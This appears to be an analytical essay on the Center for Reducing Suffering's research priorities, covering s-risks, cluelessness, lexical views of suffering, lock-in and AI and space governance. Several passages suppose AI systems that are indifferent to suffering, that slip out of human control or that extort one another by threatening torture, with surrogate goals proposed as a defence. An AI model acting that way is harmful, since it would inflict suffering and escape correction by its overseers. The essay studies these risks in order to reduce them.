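Lukas Gloor, who has also written on priorities for people concerned mainly with preventing bad outcomes, gives AI a more central place. He argues that a superintelligent AI system could have more stable goals than any person or constitution, and might control the future for millions of years. If it were indifferent to suffering, it might create suffering minds for even a slight benefit, for example in simulations or as components of its own software. A system that cared about suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid this. Alignment would achieve much of what moral advocates hope for if the system adopted the goals of people who cared about suffering.

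Gloor's support for alignment work depends on how carefully it is done, because he thinks a near miss could be worse than complete failure. A system with a flawed version of the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible might fill the universe with minds in conditions that made some of them miserable. A system with random goals would have less reason to create minds at all. He expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for people with his concerns if researchers pay little attention to these dangers, and strongly positive if they take care to avoid them.

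He and CRS differ mostly in how much they think depends on AI. Baumann says transformative AI "may or may not be" an exceptionally important way to shape the future, and he treats safety work aimed at worst cases as one priority among several. If AI soon locks in the values that govern the future, a voting reform that takes thirty years will probably come too late, and the values of a few developers will matter far more than those of the general public. If change is slower, the broader approaches have time to work. They would also still help if the danger turned out to have little to do with AI.

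### Great harm as well as great good

A near miss in alignment would be a case of people doing enormous harm while trying to help. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that such extreme harms may be a general feature of altruism. Effective altruists often hold that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons for believing this also support a heavy tail of harm, in which the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more damage than moderately harmful ones. An action with unusual influence over the future has that influence even if the person taking it has misjudged its effects.

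In *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, an essay in Vinding's collection, CRS makes a related argument about humanity as a whole. Humanity might cause s-risks, but it might also prevent some that alien civilizations would otherwise cause. Discussions of s-risks usually focus on the first possibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving humanity has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of suffering and a 10% chance of preventing 100 units that aliens would otherwise cause. Its survival then makes no difference to expected suffering, but shifting one percentage point from the first outcome to the second reduces it by 2 units. CRS tentatively concludes that, for many impartial values, it is safest to focus mostly on improving the quality of the future.

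The second tail requires aliens that humans could reach and influence. Gloor thinks a failure to prevent such suffering is unlikely because the observable universe appears empty. If the chance of preventing alien suffering were only 0.1%, humanity's survival would add 9.9 units of expected suffering in this example. Improving the quality of the future would still be worthwhile, so the practical advice does not depend on the argument about aliens.

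### Can anyone tell what helps?

The hardest objection to all this work is that nobody can tell which actions reduce suffering in the long run. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter from an online textbook on utilitarianism, sets out the reasoning. Long-term consequences far outweigh short-term ones and are generally unpredictable, so people generally can't predict the overall consequences of their actions. The natural reply is to act on expected value. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out.

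That reply is less convincing when there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Suppose a moral advocacy campaign would prevent 10 units of suffering if it succeeded and add 15 if it caused a backlash. If the chance of success is between 20% and 40%, and the chance of a backlash between 10% and 30%, the expected benefit could be anything from −2.5 to +2.5 units. Nothing in those estimates justifies choosing zero or any other number in the range.

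Vinding agrees that one further consideration can turn an apparently good action into a bad one. He recommends more research, and suggests that altruists spend at least a year each on values, causes and interventions over a 40-year career. Research could narrow the ranges above. But if the next consideration can always reverse the answer, someone who studies for three years may learn a lot and still have no more reason to be confident.

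In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and an earlier essay, both from 2025, Vinding considers what to do if research can't solve the problem. He doubts that people are completely clueless but assumes it for the sake of argument. Suppose someone gives 95% weight to a view on which all consequences count, and 5% to a view on which only those that people can realistically assess count. If the first view offers no guidance, the person can follow the second, however little weight it has. In one of his illustrative models, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, nearly all of it lies within the next 10,000 years.

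This gives people a reason to act, but which action depends on where they set the time limit. One reader of the earlier essay gave the example of a donation to make slaughter less painful. It would reduce suffering at first, but it might later raise meat prices and indirectly increase the suffering of wild animals. Whether the donation seems worthwhile could therefore depend on the time horizon, and it is hard to say why any particular horizon is the right one. Replacing time limits with another restriction on which consequences count would raise the same difficulty.

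Vinding's other reply appeals to virtue. He imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale and who could stop them at once. A compassionate general would do so without first working out the effects on the distant future. Virtue can also be a reason to be effective, since it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10. Vinding presents the appeal to virtue as a fallback for when other moral views give no guidance.

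Both replies are good reasons not to give up on reducing suffering, but they help little in choosing between CRS's options, since a compassionate person could campaign for animals, work on voting reform or study malevolence. Voting reform has some advantage because researchers can check within a few years whether it has reduced hostility, though not whether it has made an s-risk less likely. Vinding also suggests that it may be more virtuous to support a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering than one chosen at random. No s-risk intervention has a comparable record, so by that standard a donor would do better to support a proven animal charity than most of the work CRS recommends.

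## The published lists of open research questions and the turn to AI and space

CRS's main response to this uncertainty is more research. Its *Open Research Questions* page lists more than 90 entries it would like answered, in three parts. The first part, on ethics, covers the badness of suffering, objections to suffering-focused views and what ordinary people believe. The second covers macrostrategy, the study of which developments matter most over the whole course of history. The third, on interventions, covers moral advocacy, new technology, malevolent leaders and politics. Answers to some of these questions would change what people do much more than answers to others.

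### Is some suffering worse than any amount of milder pain?

Lexicality is the view that some amount of one thing is worse than any amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, where a word starting with B comes after every word starting with A. A lexical view of suffering might hold that an hour of torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. The view is attractive because nobody with a mild headache suffers anything like torture, however many other people have headaches too.

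The sequence argument against lexicality uses a pain scale from 1 (barely unpleasant) to 100 (the worst torture) and starts with one person in pain at 100 for an hour. Ten people in pain at 99 for an hour seems worse, because their pain is almost as intense and there are ten times as many of them. A hundred people at 98 seems worse again, and so does a thousand at 97. After 99 steps, the number of people is 1 followed by 99 zeros, and each has an hour of pain at level 1. If every step makes things worse, and if "worse than" carries over from step to step, this outcome is worse than the hour of torture, which lexicality implies is impossible.

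Defenders of lexicality must therefore deny that "worse than" is transitive, or find a step that doesn't make things worse. The first option is hard to accept because if A can be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, someone could keep moving to a better outcome and end up back at the start.

CRS asks whether unbearability could help defend the second option. Perhaps pain becomes unbearable at 70, meaning that the person can no longer cope and would give up anything to make it stop. The step from 70 to 69 would then change the kind of experience the person has. A defender could accept the other 98 steps and still say that no number of people at 69 is as bad as one person at 70.

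This requires a one-point difference in intensity to outweigh any difference in numbers, which is hard to believe if the two experiences are nearly alike. A defender can answer that they aren't alike, because the person at 69 is coping and the person at 70 isn't. This answer is better than drawing the line at an arbitrary intensity. But a critic can build a new sequence from slightly shorter durations, because whether pain is bearable also depends on how long it lasts. Pain at 60 may be bearable for a minute and unbearable after a week. A blurry boundary doesn't refute the view by itself, since childhood has no exact end either, but it is uncomfortable when so much depends on which side of it someone falls.

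An answer would not always change the choice between preventing two kinds of pain. If a charity could prevent either one hour of unbearable pain or 10,000 hours of mild pain, someone with a lexical view would choose the first, but so would anyone who thinks an hour of unbearable pain is more than 10,000 times as bad as an hour of mild pain. CRS notes that many views without lexicality may still favor focusing on extreme suffering in practice, because CRS expects there to be so much of it.

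Lexicality matters more if it extends to comparisons with happiness. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has explored an argument that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond a certain depth, and Vinding replied to him for CRS in 2022. On that view, the N-ratio described earlier is infinite for the worst suffering, so no amount of future happiness forecast by a longtermist would make up for a single case of it.

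### Lock-in and the timing of action

CRS asks how plausible it is that civilization will eventually reach a lasting steady state, or "lock-in", and when this is most likely to happen. DiGiovanni considers powerful AI agents an important risk factor for lock-in and thinks developers could plausibly deploy them within a few decades. The timing affects which projects are worth starting. If one project does 1 unit of good immediately and another does 3 units after 30 years, but nothing if lock-in comes first, the slower project is better unless the chance of lock-in within 30 years exceeds two thirds. The same calculation applies to CRS's emphasis on capacity building.

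CRS also asks whether "lock-in" is a well-defined concept. A world government might stay in power for a million years while its laws on animals kept changing, so advocates could still influence those laws. Or the future could be stable without anyone having chosen it, because competition kept eliminating those who used extra resources to avoid causing suffering. Preventing that would take enforceable agreements between competitors, and better values among a few leaders would do little to help.

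A related question is whether the present is the "hinge of history", a time with unusual influence over everything that follows. If civilization lasts 10,000 centuries, the chance that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10,000 before considering any other evidence. If what people now observe, such as fast progress in AI, were 1,000 times as likely in the most influential century as in any other, the chance would rise to about 9%. The Center on Long-Term Risk's older list, *Open Research Questions*, raises the possibility that the apparent importance of the present is a reason to doubt that the far future will happen on the scale people imagine.

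A patient donor who can keep money safe for 50 years only has to compare opportunities now with those in about 2076, not identify the most influential century. If AI or some other development will have settled the important matters by then, it is better to spend now, even if an earlier century was more influential than this one.

### Redirecting a threat

Surrogate goals, which give extortionists something harmless to threaten, are the most technical of the interventions. Suppose an AI system runs a city and counts the torture of its residents as a loss of 100 units. A hostile system demands 40 units of resources and threatens torture if it doesn't get them. The city's system estimates a 50% chance that the threat is serious, so refusing has an expected loss of 50, and it hands over the resources. If it had estimated the chance at 30%, it would have refused, and the hostile system might have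 tortured people.

Now the designers give the city's system the goal of keeping a platinum sphere intact. If the system treats losing the sphere as equally bad as people being tortured, the hostile system can threaten the sphere instead and be just as likely to get what it demands. It has a reason to do so if destroying the sphere takes fewer resources than torturing people, or is less likely to provoke retaliation. If the city's system then misjudges the threat and refuses, the hostile system destroys the sphere and nobody suffers.

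The surrogate goal must have roughly the right weight, as the table shows for a threat to which the city's system assigns a 50% chance of being serious.

| Loss assigned to the sphere | Expected loss from refusing | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | The city won't pay 40 to save the sphere, so the extortionist threatens people |
| 100 | 50 | The city pays 40, as it would have done to protect people |
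| 200 | 100 | The extortionist can demand up to 100, so the city is worse off than before |

Surrogate goals face other barriers. The extortionist has to believe that the system really cares about the platinum sphere, and suddenly valuing a useless object looks like a trick. The goal must survive further training and any changes the system makes to itself. Harmless threats may also become more common, since an extortionist who wouldn't dare threaten torture might be willing to threaten the sphere. And surrogate goals can't help against a sadist, who wants people to suffer.

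Researchers should overcome these barriers before AI systems start bargaining over high stakes if they can, but otherwise the effort would be better spent on preventing such conflicts. CRS doesn't have to do the technical work itself. On its *Work with us* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls safe Pareto improvements its main line of work on conflict between AI systems. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than without the change. A surrogate goal that worked perfectly would be an example.

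### A list without scores

The Center on Long-Term Risk gave the main topics on its older list a priority score out of 10, though the page is now labelled out of date. It gave 10 to the question of how suffering would differ between futures with controlled and uncontrolled AI, 8 to suffering-focused ethics, 6 to the speed and form of AI's arrival, and 4 to anthropic reasoning (what people can infer from finding themselves at a particular time and place). The remaining topics, including wild animals, aliens and possible suffering in fundamental physics, had no score.

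CRS's list shares some wording with it. Both have nearly the same entry on antifrustrationism, the view that a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied one is no better than having no preference. Both also include the question of what to conclude if someone would accept a day of torture in exchange for ten extra happy years. But CRS's list has much more on political reform and malevolent leaders, nothing on suffering in physics, and no scores.

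CRS doesn't rank its open questions, so newcomers get little guidance and critics have no order of priority to dispute. This is a real drawback for an organization that wants other people to do much of its research. CRS describes deciding which questions can wait as an ongoing task, but it doesn't publish the results.

The older scores did little to help people choose a specific project, though. Every scored item under suffering-focused ethics got 8, from difficult philosophical problems to improving a Wikipedia article. The Center on Long-Term Risk also didn't say how far a score reflected importance, ease or neglect. A single number can make a guess look more precise than it is, and may discourage someone with an unusual skill from taking up a low-scoring topic. CRS could avoid most of these problems by marking five or ten questions as urgent and explaining each choice in a sentence.

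CRS asks some good questions about itself, such as why its members might be biased in favor of suffering-focused views and how these views can avoid becoming "an accidentally harmful intellectual monoculture". One possible source of bias is evolution. An animal usually loses more from a fatal injury than it gains from one mating, so natural selection may have made pain feel stronger than pleasure. People who judge the extremes of suffering and happiness by their own experience might then underrate the best possible happiness. Vinding replied to this objection for CRS in 2022.

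Bias could also lead people to give suffering too little priority. CRS suggests that this is common because suffering is unpleasant to think about, and it cites studies in which people in pain made more sympathetic moral judgments. Vinding, at least, did not always hold his present views, and his essay collection opens with a piece on why he used to consider the absence of sentience tragic. Still, people who share a conclusion are poorly placed to find out why it might be wrong. CRS would learn more by paying a few capable critics than by asking its own staff to look for their biases.

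### From one large question to AI and space

Baumann published *Decomposing the Core Question* on CRS's website on 6 November 2026. The core question is how best to reduce suffering with limited resources. Baumann considers this too broad to answer all at once, so he divides it into questions about which forms of suffering are most important, where and when each arises, and what people could do that would probably relieve it. These correspond roughly to the ethics, macrostrategy and interventions of the main list, but they now lead toward a decision. To choose between campaigning against insect farms and working on digital minds, for example, someone would need to know how much each kind of being can suffer, how many there will be and when, and what a campaign could change. If insects turned out to feel nothing, the other questions about insect farms would no longer matter.

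CRS's newer list, *Open Questions on AI and Space*, is much narrower. It begins with AI, and CRS describes it as a set of initial directions that it expects to refine. The central questions are how developments in AI and space could increase or reduce severe suffering, above all s-risks, and how people might intervene. CRS asks on its main list how much altruists should focus on transformative AI, whereas the newer list starts from its expectation that AI and space will be especially important in its near-term work.

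AI was already prominent on the main list, so space is the bigger change. The main list has an entry on s-risks caused by alien civilizations but none on whether or how humans should settle space. The omission was strange because many s-risks could depend on space settlement.

Brian Tomasik wrote about space colonization long before CRS existed. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that colonization would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, but that people who want to reduce suffering should accept it in exchange for stronger safety measures. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, on the website Reducing Suffering, he compares colonization to Ursula Le Guin's fictional city of Omelas, whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He thinks the comparison is too favorable to colonization because he expects the future to contain far more suffering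 relative to happiness than Omelas does.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, objects that using suffering risks to argue against cosmic diversity comes dangerously close to arguing against diversity itself, and so invites totalitarianism. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to impose a single way of life on every settlement, but it has less force against minimum standards, since countries with very different cultures can all ban torture. Enforcing such standards across many star systems would require a power that could itself become a danger. Rules that settlers must satisfy before they leave would need less policing afterwards.

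CRS has launched an essay contest on space expansion and future suffering to learn more about space governance and how it could help reduce suffering. A contest is a cheap way for a small organization to collect ideas, especially in a field where it has little expertise. It will probably attract people who already agree with CRS, so a prize for the best criticism would be useful.

### Suffering-focused AI governance

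In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, published in July 2026, CRS proposes a field that would study how the institutions, policies and norms that shape AI can reduce suffering. Researchers would compare areas such as public health, warfare, animal welfare and AI welfare by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. They would also examine existing proposals, which usually address other dangers, and suggest changes. For instance, a rule that requires developers to report signs that a model could help build bioweapons might also cover signs that a model can suffer.

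CRS argues that suffering has received comparatively little attention in AI governance, although virtually every plausible moral theory treats it as deeply important. This argument is most convincing for animals and artificial minds. People who work on preventing wars or pandemics may seldom mention suffering, but they are already trying to prevent a great deal of it. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* makes the stronger argument that aligning powerful AI with current values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even lock them in. For example, an obedient AI system could run factory farms more efficiently, and this would count as a success by the standards of conventional alignment work.

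CRS's official description of its work has changed too. A copy of its *About us* page stored on 7 September 2026 lists two lines of research, suffering-focused ethics and practical priorities. A copy stored on 26 November adds a third, on how advanced AI or space expansion could lead to worst-case outcomes and how to mitigate those risks. CRS was already interested in AI governance before this change. In February, it published a post on protecting animals through AI governance, which invited people with experience in the field to get in touch.

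### Is CRS still agnostic about AI?

CRS's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, from April 2026, gives arguments for and against focusing on AI. The main argument in favor is that AI could allow harmful values to dominate the future, either because a group uses it to entrench its power or because humans lose control altogether. Even without such lock-in, AI could lead to vast suffering through conflict, larger factory farms or artificial minds. CRS also cites evidence from the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been growing exponentially. On this argument, people should take any chance to steer the technology while they still can.

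On the other side, CRS notes doubts that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, as electricity did. Economic and strategic pressures may leave a small group of altruists little influence over AI, and many other people already work on it. It is also unclear what the altruists should do. Even progress on alignment could make AI more useful to malicious people.

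The doubts about the technology have weakened the most, because AI systems have advanced considerably since April. It is still as doubtful as before what a small charity can contribute, and arguably more so now that so many others are paying attention. CRS ends by recommending a middle course. It would take AI seriously without letting it dominate, build a field around suffering-focused governance, and study neglected topics such as artificial suffering and cooperation between AI systems. It would also be ready to act more directly if necessary.

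In its *Strategic Plan*, CRS says it remains "agnostic about how we could best influence" transformative AI. The same sentence appears in a copy of the plan from December 2024, well before the turn to AI and space. CRS is seeking $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers, who would identify and develop ways to reduce s-risks through AI governance, space governance or both.

Strictly speaking, these positions are consistent. An organization can be agnostic about how to influence AI and still think the question important enough to pay people to study it, and it would need researchers less if it already knew the answer. Hiring them also fits the middle course that CRS recommended in April.

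In its plan, CRS warns against settling too early on one focus area, but it has since singled out two, AI and space governance. It now has about 3 full-time equivalents, so hiring two full-time researchers for these areas would put at least 40% of its staff time into them. The same money could instead pay for research on malevolent leaders or on representing animals in politics, where CRS already has some expertise. There may be good reasons to prefer AI and space, above all the speed of AI progress, but CRS should add those reasons to the plan and say what evidence would make it change course.
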